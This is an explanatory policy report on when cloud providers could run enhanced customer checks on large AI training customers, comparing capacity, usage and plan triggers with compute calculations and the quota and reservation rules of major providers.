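# When to run enhanced checks on large cloud customers: before an AI training run or after the compute is used

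## How a customer gets training compute, and where a check can be placed

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Most developers cannot build and run that much hardware themselves, so they rent it from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. They usually rent it as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies processors, storage and networking, and the customer runs its own software on them. Providers can verify who their customers are through a know-your-customer (KYC) check, as banks do. Some officials, companies and researchers also want an enhanced check for the largest AI customers, which would look more closely at who owns the customer, what it wants the chips for and what workload it intends to run. Any rule requiring an enhanced check has to specify what triggers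 it, which could be the first request for chips, the bill for using them, or something in between. That choice determines whether the check happens before the model exists or only afterwards.

*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) traces the US effort to impose know-your-customer (KYC) checks on cloud providers to three worries: hackers run operations from rented American servers, Chinese firms can rent the chips that export controls stop them from buying, and the most capable models may be dangerous whoever trains them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) argue that renting is a good place to intervene, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip. They concede that some worrying models, in biochemistry for instance, need little compute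 and would escape such a scheme. The worry about China has already led to a rule on remote access to restricted chips, reported in November in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Haslam, 2026). In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) called for wider KYC measures. According to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026), the company's president, Brad Smith, wants Washington to make providers screen customers who develop AI and report questionable behaviour.

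### From account to invoice

Suppose a company wants to train a language model on 16,000 H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. It first opens an account with a cloud provider, which collects a name, a billing address, payment details, and the IP addresses and devices used to log in. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with six commercial providers and the privacy policies of several, notes that a customer can fake much of this information. Even if all of it is true, the provider knows only who the customer is at this stage, not how much computing they will want. Most people who open cloud accounts will never want much.

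The provider sets a quota on each new account, which is a ceiling on how much of a resource the account may run at once. A company that wants 16,000 chips has to ask for a higher quota. That request is the provider's first indication of how many chips the customer wants, of what type and where. The number is only a rough guide to use, because a customer may ask for more than it ever runs.

The customer next rents machines on demand, billed by the second or the hour, or reserves them for days to months. A company that needs 16,000 chips for half a year will want to reserve them, since it cannot count on finding that many available. Egan and Heim observe that many contracts specify the total amount of compute, although some customers buy more as they go. The order also normally specifies the type of cluster and how the chips are connected. So before any chips are used, the provider may know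 how many the customer will have, for how long, and how fast they are. The provider can also ask what the compute is for, but Egan and Heim acknowledge that the answer can be hard to verify.

The provider then provisions the cluster by assigning particular machines to the customer and linking them. Machines need a fast connection to share one training job easily. Heim and colleagues treat tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast common network as a sign that the customer probably intends to train a large model. That sign is becoming less reliable. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that frontier developers still prefer big clusters, but that newer training methods make it more feasible to spread a large run over scattered hardware.

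Once the job is running, the provider can observe power draw and traffic between machines, and some providers also record how busy each chip is. They do not normally see the customer's code or data, but the indirect evidence is still fairly good, because a large training run tends to keep its chips steadily busy, with regular communication inside the cluster and little traffic to the outside. Heim and colleagues cite software that used such measurements to identify AI workloads with 95% accuracy on a research dataset, though they doubt that a 5% error rate would be tolerable if each false alarm went to a regulator. The figure also comes from customers who had no reason to hide their workloads. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against disguised workloads.

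Throughout, a meter counts chip-hours (one chip for one hour). The provider needs this count for billing, which makes it the most dependable record in the sequence. Heim and colleagues judge it very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter, and Ansari rates billing records as a monitoring tool that providers could use today. The invoice then adds up the chip-hours for the billing period, giving an accurate account of computing that has already happened.

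### From chip-hours to compute

Proposals usually measure training in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. To convert chips and hours into FLOP, the provider needs one formula, which Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, set out for auditors of cloud providers:

compute used = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

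Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves. It is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

Now take the company with 16,000 H100s. Each has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilization, the cluster performs

16,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.33 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

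At that rate, reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 15.8 million seconds, or 183 days, and uses about 70 million metered chip-hours. The 10^26 target comes from Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs of that size. President Biden signed the order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The provider can easily establish three of the four terms, but utilization is harder. A provider that cannot measure it can multiply the billed hours by a default figure, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest. If the company achieves 50% utilization instead of 40%, it reaches 10^26 FLOP after 146 days, and at 30% it takes 244 days. A provider using the wrong default could therefore misjudge the date by one or two months.

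Computing power is a rate, the FLOP per second available to a customer at a given moment, while compute is the total FLOP the customer performs over time. Rules can set thresholds on either, and a customer can exceed one kind without exceeding the other. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, lists thresholds of both kinds. Executive Order 14110 also set both, with reporting thresholds of 10^26 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. The 16,000 H100s have a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second, less than a sixth of the cluster threshold, so a developer could have trained a reportable model on them in half a year without having to report the cluster.

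### What can start the check

A capacity trigger starts the enhanced check when a customer requests, reserves, contracts for or is given access to a set amount of computing power, whether or not the customer uses it. The trigger depends on the number of chips and their peak speed, and sometimes on the length of the rental. The provider knows all of this by the time it signs the contract, and some of it from the quota request.

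A usage trigger starts the check when a customer's metered consumption passes a set threshold. Total compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, their utilization and the elapsed time, so the provider has to wait while the customer runs the chips. The threshold can be in FLOP or, more simply, in chip-hours.

A plan trigger starts a duty when someone intends or knows that a training run will pass a set amount of compute. It relies on a forecast of the same product, which the developer is best placed to make. A US rule proposed in 2024 took this form. According to Allison and Triolo, a provider that became aware of a foreign customer's plan to train a large model would have had to report the compute the run was expected to need and its start and completion dates. They add that providers can tell when a customer is using a great deal of capacity, but would have to rely on the customer's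 word for much of what they would report about training.

These types can overlap. Egan and Heim want providers to check any project that seeks to cross a threshold of total FLOP. That threshold resembles a usage trigger, but providers will be able to identify many such projects from the contract, so they need metering mainly for customers who buy a little compute at a time.

### What happens to service meanwhile

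An enhanced check may be slow, for example if it involves tracing owners through several countries. If the rule doesn't specify what the customer may do in the meantime, the provider has to decide. Under a hold, the customer gets no access, or no further access, until the provider finishes the check. Under a cap, the customer has access up to a fixed limit. If the customer is allowed to proceed, service runs as normal and the provider intervenes only if the check finds a problem.

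Heim and colleagues discuss versions of the first two. A regulator could require a hold, in which providers refuse compute for a training run above a threshold until the developer proves it has notified the government or obtained approval. Providers could also slow access or limit certain workloads while approval is pending, which Heim and colleagues compare to a bank temporarily flagging a transaction for review. Neither requires new equipment, since providers can already control how much compute each customer uses, as Heim and Egan told the US government in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*.

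How much training the company can do before the provider reaches a decision depends on how long the check takes and what the provider allows in the meantime. If the check takes 30 days and the company with 16,000 chips may proceed, it completes about 16% of its 10^26 FLOP. With a cap of 2,000 chips it completes 2%, enough to test its software but not to make much progress on the model. With a hold it completes none. The harm from a hold depends heavily on its timing. A hold before the cluster starts makes the company wait a month, while a hold in the middle of a run leaves 16,000 chips idle that somebody has to pay for.

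### Two ways to check the wrong customer

A badly placed trigger can lead a provider to check customers who never train anything large. The same cluster can host one big training run, many small ones, or a finished model that answers users' questions, and Heim and colleagues stress that a customer's total compute is only an upper limit on the size of any single job. Triggers based on computing capacity are open to this error. One of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, by Aguirre, would license or monitor computing above 10^18 FLOP per second, roughly the peak of 1,000 H100s. If that figure were applied to cloud customers, a company that rented such a cluster for a month would face a check, although at 40% utilization it could put only about 10^24 FLOP into a model, a tenth of the proposal's own threshold for total training compute.

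Usage triggers have this problem too, because the meter counts every kind of work. A company that answers users' questions on 4,000 H100s would, at the same assumed utilization, pass 10^26 FLOP in about two years without training anything. One fix is to count usage over a limited period, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest chip-hours per quarter as one possible measure. But the threshold has to suit the period. The company with 16,000 chips uses about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a quarter, so a threshold of 10^26 FLOP per quarter would miss its 183-day run.

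The opposite error is to check a customer whose run is already finished. If a usage trigger is set at 10^26 FLOP and the developer planned a run of exactly that size, the provider starts its check on the day the model is complete, or some weeks later if it works from invoices. By then the customer may have copied the model elsewhere, and cutting off its chips will not undo the training. The lead time, which is the time between the trigger and the end of the training run, is zero in this case. A capacity trigger at the signing of the contract would have given at least 183 days, plus the time the company waited for its cluster. To avoid late checks, Egan and Heim want providers to monitor use continuously so that customers approaching the threshold are checked before they reach it.

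All of this assumes that one provider supplies the whole run. A developer who trains for three months with one company and three with another may stay below a FLOP threshold at both. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate computing speed as well as total compute, because each provider would see only half the operations but a cluster fast enough for the full run. A developer who splits the run across chips at several providers at once is harder to spot, because the speed at each provider also falls. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information about such customers, though they note that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other.

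## Quotas, reservations and contracts at cloud providers

A provider can run an enhanced check before training only if it learns early that a large order is coming. Providers usually do, because a new customer typically has no access to the best chips and has to request a quota, reserve machines or negotiate a contract before running anything large. Providers' staff already review some of these requests, though mostly to prevent fraud and ration scarce chips, and software handles others within a minute.

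### Asking for a quota

New Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts have quotas of zero for machines with Nvidia's training chips and for those with Amazon's own Trainium chips, according to AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*. A customer therefore can't rent any of these machines on demand until AWS raises the quota. AWS's *Requesting a quota increase* explains that software usually approves small increases, while larger requests go to support staff, who can grant all, part or none of the increase. SkyPilot's *Requesting Quota Increase*, a guide for people who run jobs on several clouds, puts the usual wait at a few days and advises them to answer any emails about what the machines are for. A respondent in *In general how receptive is Amazon to service quotas increase requests*, a thread on AWS's community forum, warns that AWS may reject a large request if the use is unclear.

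Microsoft's cloud, Azure, works similarly. Microsoft says a support engineer handles requests for quotas that customers can't adjust themselves. A quota doesn't guarantee chips, and Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas for resources with Azure AI Studio* describes a quota as only "a credit limit on Azure resources". Because chips are scarce, an answer in *Why are my all my GPU quota increases failing*, on Microsoft's question site, recommends applying one to three months before the chips are needed. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) A customer who follows this advice gives the provider enough time for most enhanced checks.

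But the existing reviews have a different purpose. AWS's *How do I increase my service quotas* says the limits are meant to keep machines available and reduce billing risks for new customers. Microsoft cites fraud and limited capacity. Reviews for these purposes don't require finding out who ultimately owns a customer or what model it plans to train.

The reviews can also stop customers who pose no obvious danger. In *Blocked by Automated GPU Quota Denials on Academic/Research Grant*, a postdoctoral researcher with a Google educational grant complains that an automated system instantly refused to raise their limit from one GPU to two. In *Quota*, another thread on Google's developer forum, Bavireddy says that eligibility depends on how much the customer has used the service before, and refers people to the sales team. Two forum threads can't show how often this happens. But a customer's spending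 history is a poor guide to whether its next training run deserves scrutiny, so a provider adding an enhanced check would have to ask new questions and question far fewer customers.

Quotas are also awkward to convert into computing power. AWS counts them in virtual processors (vCPUs) rather than AI chips, and one quota covers a whole family of machines. In an example from AWS, a customer can use the same 192 vCPUs for two older machines with 16 Nvidia A100 chips in total, or for one newer machine with eight B200s and about 3.6 times the total peak computing power. The customer can switch after AWS grants the quota. A capacity trigger based on quotas would therefore have to be calculated for the fastest chips the quota allows, or include a new check when the customer changes machines.

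### Reserving chips on a website

For customers who would rather reserve chips than rent them on demand, AWS and Google both sell short reservations through their websites.

AWS calls its version Capacity Blocks. A block can hold up to 64 machines, and an organization can have up to 256 machines in blocks on any date, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*. Most of the relevant machines have eight Nvidia chips, so these limits come to 512 chips in one block and 2,048 across all blocks. A block can start between 30 minutes and eight weeks after purchase. It can last from one to 182 days, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*.

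The customer pays the full price up front and can't cancel. AWS confirms the reservation at once but marks it as awaiting payment. AWS releases the machines if the payment hasn't gone through within 12 hours or by five minutes before the reservation starts, whichever comes first, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*.

Capacity Blocks don't count towards the on-demand quota, but AWS Fundamentals, an independent guide to the service, lists separate quotas for them, with a default of zero for each type of machine. If these defaults apply to a new customer, it will have to request an increase before its first purchase, and a person would probably review a large request.

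Google doesn't require a quota for its equivalent. Customers can reserve up to 80 GPU machines per request (640 chips, at eight per machine) for one to 90 days, according to Google Cloud's *About future reservation requests in calendar mode*. Google reviews each request within a minute, and the only reason it gives for a failed request is a shortage of machines in the chosen location. The reservation must start at least 87 hours after the request, and Google doesn't charge until it starts. Customers can also reserve up to 1,024 of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, with only six hours' notice.

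Azure has no such delay. According to Microsoft's *On-demand capacity reservation*, customers can use reserved machines immediately and keep them until they delete the reservation. But the reservation fails if the customer's quota is too small, so Microsoft could still run an enhanced check when the customer asks for a larger quota.

### Negotiating a contract

For larger orders, customers deal with the provider's staff. According to Google Cloud's *Reserve capacity through your account team*, the customer tells its account team the machine type, number, location, and start and end dates. Google drafts a reservation, and the customer submits it. Google then approves it within minutes and automatically raises the quota if necessary. Once Google begins provisioning the machines, the customer can't cancel and must pay from the start date whether or not it uses them. Reservations of a year or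 longer come with a formal commitment, which earns a discount.

These details are almost everything a capacity trigger needs, but they don't include what the chips are for. An account manager may well ask, since large customers often need help designing a cluster, but a rule couldn't rely on the manager asking.

Crusoe, a cloud company that specialises in GPUs, sends its customers to a salesperson much sooner. Crusoe's *GPU Quota vs Capacity* explains that customers can get H100s, B200s and other top training chips only through a reserved contract, and raising the quota won't help. The contract specifies the hardware and the price, and both must be in place before the customer can start a machine. For other chips, Crusoe's support team can raise a quota itself after the customer gives its name, the number of GPUs and a brief description of the use. A check when the contract is signed would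 therefore reach everyone who rents Crusoe's most powerful chips directly, but a rule would still need a minimum size because some of those customers want very few chips.

### The largest run without a negotiated contract

The limits on self-service reservations let us estimate how much training a customer could do without negotiating. The estimates assume that the customer reserves as much as it can, uses every chip for one training run and achieves 40% utilization throughout. For the B200, they also assume a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, about 2.3 times the H100's.

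| Reservation | Chips | Days | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Google request, H100s | 640 | 90 | 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| One AWS block, H100s | 512 | 182 | 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| One AWS block, B200s | 512 | 182 | 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| AWS maximum across blocks, H100s | 2,048 | 182 | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| AWS maximum across blocks, B200s | 2,048 | 182 | 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

A customer can't reach 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in the EU's AI Act, with a single reservation of these sizes. It can by combining blocks at AWS, which would take about 63 days on B200s.

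It would fall well short of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Executive Order 14110. At the AWS maximum, a 10^26 FLOP run would take almost four years on H100s. On B200s, it would take 628 days and require four consecutive rounds of reservations. At Google, finishing within 90 days would take 51 simultaneous requests for H100s. Google lists no limit on the number of requests, but would need to have more than 32,000 chips available. If 10^26 FLOP counts as frontier scale, a developer will in practice need a negotiated contract to reach it.

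Even the smaller total is hard to reach. AWS places the machines within one block close together but doesn't promise the same for separate blocks, so connections might be slower in a run across four or more of them. AWS may not have enough machines available, and it doesn't offer 64-machine blocks for every chip in every location. At the US rates in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, set before an update due in October 2026, 2,048 H100s for 182 days would also cost about $46 million, and the same number of B200s about $111 million. The customer has to pay in advance, so AWS would at least have a large payment to trace.

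Two other factors could raise the estimate. Developers can do much of their training in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the B200's peak speed and could bring the AWS maximum close to 6 × 10^25 FLOP if utilization did not fall. Customers can also reserve up to 64 machines for up to 182 days through SageMaker, Amazon's managed service for machine learning, according to AWS's *Reserve capacity with training plans*. If these machines don't count towards the limit on Capacity Blocks, each full reservation would add a quarter to the total.

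The limits have also grown quickly. In November 2024, a block could last only 28 days, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks expands to new regions* (2024), so 512 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The same number of chips can now perform six and a half times as much in one block, only because AWS lengthened the maximum term. A rule that exempted self-service sales as too small to matter could be out of date within a couple of years.

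### How well capacity predicts training

How often a capacity trigger catches customers who never train anything large depends on whether it counts quotas, reservations or contracts.

Quotas are the weakest evidence because AWS charges nothing for a higher limit and customers have good reasons to ask for more than they need. Each AWS quota applies to one region, a group of data centres in one area, and providers advise customers to try other regions when chips run out. A company that wants 1,000 chips might therefore get a quota for 1,000 in each of five regions and use whichever has space. Its quotas would add up to 5,000 chips, five times what it wants.

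Reservations are better evidence of use, because the customer pays for them whether or not it uses them. Leaving 2,048 H100s idle would waste about $255,000 a day at AWS's rates. Customers can share a reserved block between accounts, which AWS (2026) promotes as a way to keep the machines in continuous use.

Some customers buy reservations partly as insurance. Microsoft recommends reserving a base of GPUs and other scarce machines, then renting more when demand rises. AWS bills list used and unused time in a block on separate lines, and its *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing* describes a similar entry for ordinary reservations. Providers could therefore calculate how much of their large customers' reserved capacity sits idle. Those figures, broken down by reservation size, would be the best evidence of how many checks a capacity trigger would waste on unused chips.

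Even a fully used reservation may involve no training. Google offers its calendar reservations for training, fine-tuning, scientific simulations and short surges in inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests). AWS suggests its largest linked machines for both training and inference. In *Manage and retire EC2 Capacity Reservations for electronic design automation workloads*, AWS account managers Singh and Varghese advise companies on using reservations, including Capacity Blocks, to design computer chips.

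The largest contracts can also be misleading, because they may not be for training. DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic* reports that Anthropic, which trains some of the most capable models, will lease this capacity for CPU workloads. CPUs are general-purpose processors and contribute little to training a large model compared with AI chips. A trigger set in dollars would catch this deal immediately, while one based on the peak speed of AI chips might not, which is the better result if the purpose is to find large training runs.

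So capacity is fairly good evidence that a customer could train a large model, and paid capacity is good evidence that it will use the chips for something, but the provider has to ask what that use is. In April 2026, Google Cloud required customers reserving one type of TPU, the v5e, to choose between "batch" work such as training and "serving" work such as inference, according to an earlier version of its *About future reservation requests in calendar mode*. Customers who chose serving could reserve no more than eight chips. The current version doesn't mention the choice.

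A customer could lie in answer to such a question, but the answer would still let the provider quickly rule out most large inference customers. Once the machines were running, the provider could also compare the customer's answer with the pattern of network traffic and chip activity.

### Customers a capacity trigger can miss

The opposite problem is a customer who gathers enough chips for a large run without making a large request.

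A customer might avoid manual review by growing slowly. AWS raises on-demand quotas automatically as a customer's use increases, and Google Cloud says it may do the same. AWS's automatic system follows fixed criteria, while the engineers who review manual requests can consider the context, according to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions*. The automatic criteria may be stricter, but a customer who keeps meeting them might never deal with an engineer. A trigger based only on the size of each request would miss this customer, so after each increase the provider would have to add up everything the customer can run.

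Extensions create the same problem with time. According to AWS's *Extend Capacity Blocks*, a customer can buy a short block and extend it repeatedly, up to a total of 182 days, as long as AWS has the machines. With 2,048 H100s, each 14-day purchase covers about 10^24 FLOP, and thirteen cover 1.3 × 10^25. A rule that estimates the size of a run by multiplying chips by days has to include the earlier purchases at each extension. A rule based only on the number of chips would catch the customer at the first block.

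A customer can also spread its capacity across separate limits. On-demand machines and Capacity Blocks have different quotas, and so does spot capacity (spare machines that providers typically sell at a discount and can take back), as AWS's *Spot Instance quotas* describes. These quotas apply to each account and region, and Azure's apply to each subscription. A provider that checks each quota separately could miss a customer whose total capacity is large. For Capacity Blocks, AWS already has a limit of 256 machines across all the accounts in an organization. This works only if the customer has registered its accounts as one organization, which a customer trying to avoid a check wouldn't do.

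Spot capacity is unattractive for training a very large model. Microsoft evicts Azure spot customers whenever it needs the machines back, and losing even a few machines can stall a job that depends on all of them. Spot capacity is more plausible as a supplement, or for training methods that tolerate interruptions. On-demand machines are steadier, but a customer can't count on finding thousands of them free in the same place. These limits already discourage customers from training very large models on spot or on-demand machines, which reduces the need for a rule.

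Resellers are harder to deal with. A reseller might lease 10,000 chips from a large provider and rent them out to 50 customers. The provider would check the reseller as one very large customer but learn nothing about the 50. A developer could also rent from several resellers and look small to each. To close this gap, a rule would have to make resellers either check their own customers or give the names of the largest ones to the provider that owns the chips.

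### Fitting a check into the sale

It is already normal practice for a provider to hold an order while examining it. AWS customers can request a reservation for some machines between five and 120 days in advance. AWS then places the request in an "assessing" state, usually for no more than five days, while it considers the size, the timing and the forecast supply. The customer receives no machines during this time, and none at all if AWS decides it can't support the request, according to AWS's *Concepts for Amazon EC2 Capacity Reservations*. AWS uses this hold to check supply rather than the customer. These reservations also don't cover the chips that matter most. AWS's *Reserve compute capacity with EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations* lists the eligible machine families, which include neither the main Nvidia training machines nor those with Trainium.

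Google's 87-hour minimum lead time for GPUs would allow a short check without delaying the customer. Google could confirm a well-known company's identity and plans in that time, and the customer wouldn't pay for idle chips because Google charges nothing before the start. Tracing the owners of an unfamiliar company could take longer. Google would then have to postpone the start or let the customer begin with fewer machines.

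A check before training is harder to fit into AWS's Capacity Blocks. A customer can buy a block that starts in half an hour, and pays for all of it upfront. If AWS held the machines for a 30-day check, the customer would lose 16% of a 182-day block, and someone would have to bear that cost. If AWS let the customer start during the check, the check would finish with 152 days left in the block. AWS could still stop the run then, but the customer would already have completed about a sixth of it.

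AWS could avoid this choice by running the enhanced check when a customer asks for a Capacity Block quota above, for example, 1,000 chips. Approved customers could then buy blocks as quickly as they do now. Most customers would never reach that level. Those who did would wait once, before paying for anything, and AWS would need to repeat the check only if they wanted a much higher limit or their ownership changed.

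Checks are easiest to add to negotiated contracts, which are also where frontier-scale runs are most likely to appear. The provider knows the size of the order and has staff in contact with the customer. It can collect ownership documents during price negotiations and use the contract to delay access until the check is complete. The contract would also need a term covering customers who fail the check. Under Google's current terms, the customer owes payment from the start date regardless of use, which would be hard to defend if Google were denying the customer access.

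## The research proposals of 2023 to 2025: thresholds read from billing records

The most detailed research proposals for customer checks define a large customer by the total compute it uses, which a provider can calculate from its billing records. The researchers expected providers to identify most large training runs earlier, from the contract. But if the contract doesn't reveal the total, the provider has to wait for usage records, and a big enough cluster can finish a frontier-scale run in less than a month.

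### Where Egan and Heim put the threshold

In October 2023, US cloud providers did not have to verify who was renting their advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim wanted the government to require a check on customers above a threshold of total FLOP. They suggested starting at roughly the training compute of GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models at the time. Only a handful of models would have qualified, and their developers could afford the paperwork, since one estimate put the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million. The government would review the threshold regularly and might lower it as developers learned to get the same results from less compute, or raise it if society became better at managing the risks.

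The check resembles the one a bank runs when a company opens an account. The customer might have to supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors, and the identity of anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would also explain in general terms why it wanted the compute. The provider would compare the answers with government registries and report any customer that matched a high-risk profile.

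Egan and Heim give two slightly different answers on when the KYC check should start. In their main text, the provider checks customers as they approach the threshold. In their appendix, the provider sets warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold to stay aware of the customer, and starts the KYC procedures at 100%. A customer who hasn't completed them by then loses access. The scheme makes most sense if the provider starts the check at the first warning and treats the threshold as the deadline.

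Egan and Heim acknowledge that a customer's total compute use only becomes clear over time, so it is hard to identify in advance who will cross the threshold. They think this will seldom matter, because orders this large normally go through a sales team. They also expect most customers to use far less than the threshold and a few to use far more, so a warning would rarely go to a customer who was going to stop just short of it.

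The same two researchers took the idea to the US Commerce Department that December. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) argued that providers can already monitor and control each customer's compute through standard billing practices. They adopted the 10^26 FLOP threshold from Executive Order 14110 and repeated the 50% and 80% warnings. By their calculation, a 60-day run of that size would need at least 48,000 H100s and cost at least $350 million, which no provider would overlook.

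Heim and Egan wrote that customers who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate. AWS now lets an organization reserve four times as many through its website. Customers can therefore accumulate a substantial fraction of 10^26 FLOP without a negotiated contract, and the gap between the two groups may be narrower than it was in 2023. Providers could check this by sorting their customers by total compute.

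### What the records can show

Heim and colleagues developed the idea further in 2024. They want providers to secure AI models against theft and to take on three roles that bear on customer checks. Providers would be record keepers who store data about customers and their usage, verifiers who compare what customers have told them with that data, and enforcers who restrict or cut off customers who break the rules. For example, a developer might say it used its chips to train several small models, which would exempt it from a rule on large ones. The provider could verify this by checking whether the pattern of use was consistent with the claim, and flag the case if it wasn't.

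This depends on knowing the type of workload and how much compute it has consumed. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably determine both from data they largely already have.

Under one proposal, a provider would identify the type of workload by first listing the few hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. It would run known workloads on each and record their patterns. When a customer asked for one of those configurations, the provider would ask what it was for, compare the answer with the observed pattern, and follow up on unclear cases. Providers currently cannot determine finer details, such as which dataset a developer used, without access to the developer's code or data.

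A provider can estimate compute either by applying an assumed utilization to its billing records or by using hardware measurements, such as chip counters, memory traffic, or power draw.

The choice matters a great deal for customers who reserve capacity. Suppose a company reserves 16,000 H100s for 183 days but leaves them idle for half that time. An estimate based on billed hours and 40% utilization comes to 10^26 FLOP, while counters on the chips would show about half as much. A threshold based on billed hours would therefore measure the compute available to the customer, although it is meant to measure the compute used. To avoid this, the provider has to separate idle hours from used ones, and preferably measure utilization as well.

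Customers can also try to stay under a threshold by splitting a job into smaller ones or spreading it over several accounts. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist developed a way to detect this based on what cloud providers can realistically observe.

### Refusing compute to unverified customers

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more restrictive system, a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments halt dangerous training runs worldwide. Cloud providers would verify the identity and intended projects of large users, log all access by identity, and deny compute above a set threshold to anyone they hadn't verified. Penalties for providers that failed to comply could rise from fines to criminal prosecution.

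This is a hold, but how early it takes effect depends on whether the threshold is set in total FLOP or FLOP per second. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss both without choosing one for the customer check. A limit on FLOP per second would prevent an unverified customer from ever getting a cluster above the limit, while a limit of 10^26 total FLOP would let the same customer rent 100,000 H100s and train for 29 days before the provider had to refuse anything.

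Al Ramiah and colleagues also describe a way to put the meter in the chip. Each chip would have a budget of FLOP and would slow down or shut off when it ran out, until the user got a new licence. The authority issuing licences could set the first budget low, so that the user had to apply well before a large run finished. Manufacturers could add this to existing chips through a software update, but Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a well-resourced user might tamper with it or forge licences.

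Work from 2026 still uses billing records, but for other purposes. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers report each large customer's total compute to the US government or an accredited auditor twice a year. This would be a reasonable way to find out whether a provider had exceeded a limit on sales to foreign customers, but the reports would be far too infrequent to warn of a training run, since 100,000 H100s could complete six runs of 10^26 FLOP between them. Ansari's catalogue of ways to govern compute includes warnings at fractions of a threshold.

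### The case for counting use

The best argument for a usage trigger is that it depends on compute the customer has already used. Neither the provider nor the customer has to forecast anything, and a customer can't avoid the check by describing a training run as something else. If a regulator later asks why the provider checked one company and not another, the provider can show how many chip-hours each used. A decision based on what a customer seemed likely to do would be much harder to defend.

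Reading the threshold from billing records also spares customers who request a lot of compute but use little of it from enhanced checks. A company with quotas for 1,000 H100s in each of five regions may never run more than 200 chips. At 40% utilization, those 200 chips would take 40 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Metering also works well for gradual growth, because a running total includes every extension and added machine, as long as the provider links the customer's accounts. It accounts for faster chips too, because the provider converts hours on each chip type into the same unit.

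*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an earlier judgement that KYC for cloud providers is incompatible with privacy rules. Checks triggered by metered use still require identity documents, but only from customers who have already used a great deal of compute. Heim and colleagues add that privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR mainly protect individuals, while nearly all of these customers are companies.

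These are good reasons to meter large customers, but not necessarily to delay a check until usage crosses the threshold. Whether a provider should wait depends on how much of the training run would be left by then.

### How much warning a meter gives

For a run that ends exactly at the threshold, the calculation is simple:

lead time = (1 − alarm level) × length of the run

The alarm level is the fraction of the threshold at which the provider starts the check. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29 days on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization, compared with 183 days on 16,000. The table also shows results for the faster B200, using the same utilization and 16-bit arithmetic.

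| Cluster | Full run | Left after 10% alarm | Left after 50% alarm | Left after 80% alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 H100s | 183 days | 165 days | 91 days | 37 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 29 days | 26 days | 15 days | 6 days |
| 16,000 B200s | 80 days | 72 days | 40 days | 16 days |
| 100,000 B200s | 13 days | 12 days | 6 days | 3 days |

Even the 80% warning leaves five weeks when the customer has 16,000 H100s, but it leaves less than three days when the customer has 100,000 B200s. If the customer with B200s trained in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization, all of its times would halve, and the whole run would take less than a week.

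These figures assume the provider notices the alarm immediately. If it relies on monthly invoices, it may not see the alarm until the run is over. Suppose a customer starts training on 100,000 H100s two days before the billing month closes. The first invoice shows about 7% of the threshold, too little to trigger a 10% alarm. The second arrives a month later, a few days after training ends. With 100,000 B200s, a customer could start on the 10th and finish on the 23rd without any invoice in between.

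The lead time is longer if the run is much larger than the threshold. A developer planning 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would pass 10^26 with 117 days left. A regulator mainly worried about runs of that size could therefore set the threshold at 10^26 and get a useful warning from the meter. But developers with the largest runs also tend to have the largest clusters, which shortens the lead time. On 500,000 H100s, the same run would have 23 days left.

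### How long a check takes

Avellar and Grunewald describe much the same check for chip exporters. It includes screening the customer against several government lists, resolving any warning signs and submitting a signed form. They don't estimate how long the check takes, which will vary a lot between customers.

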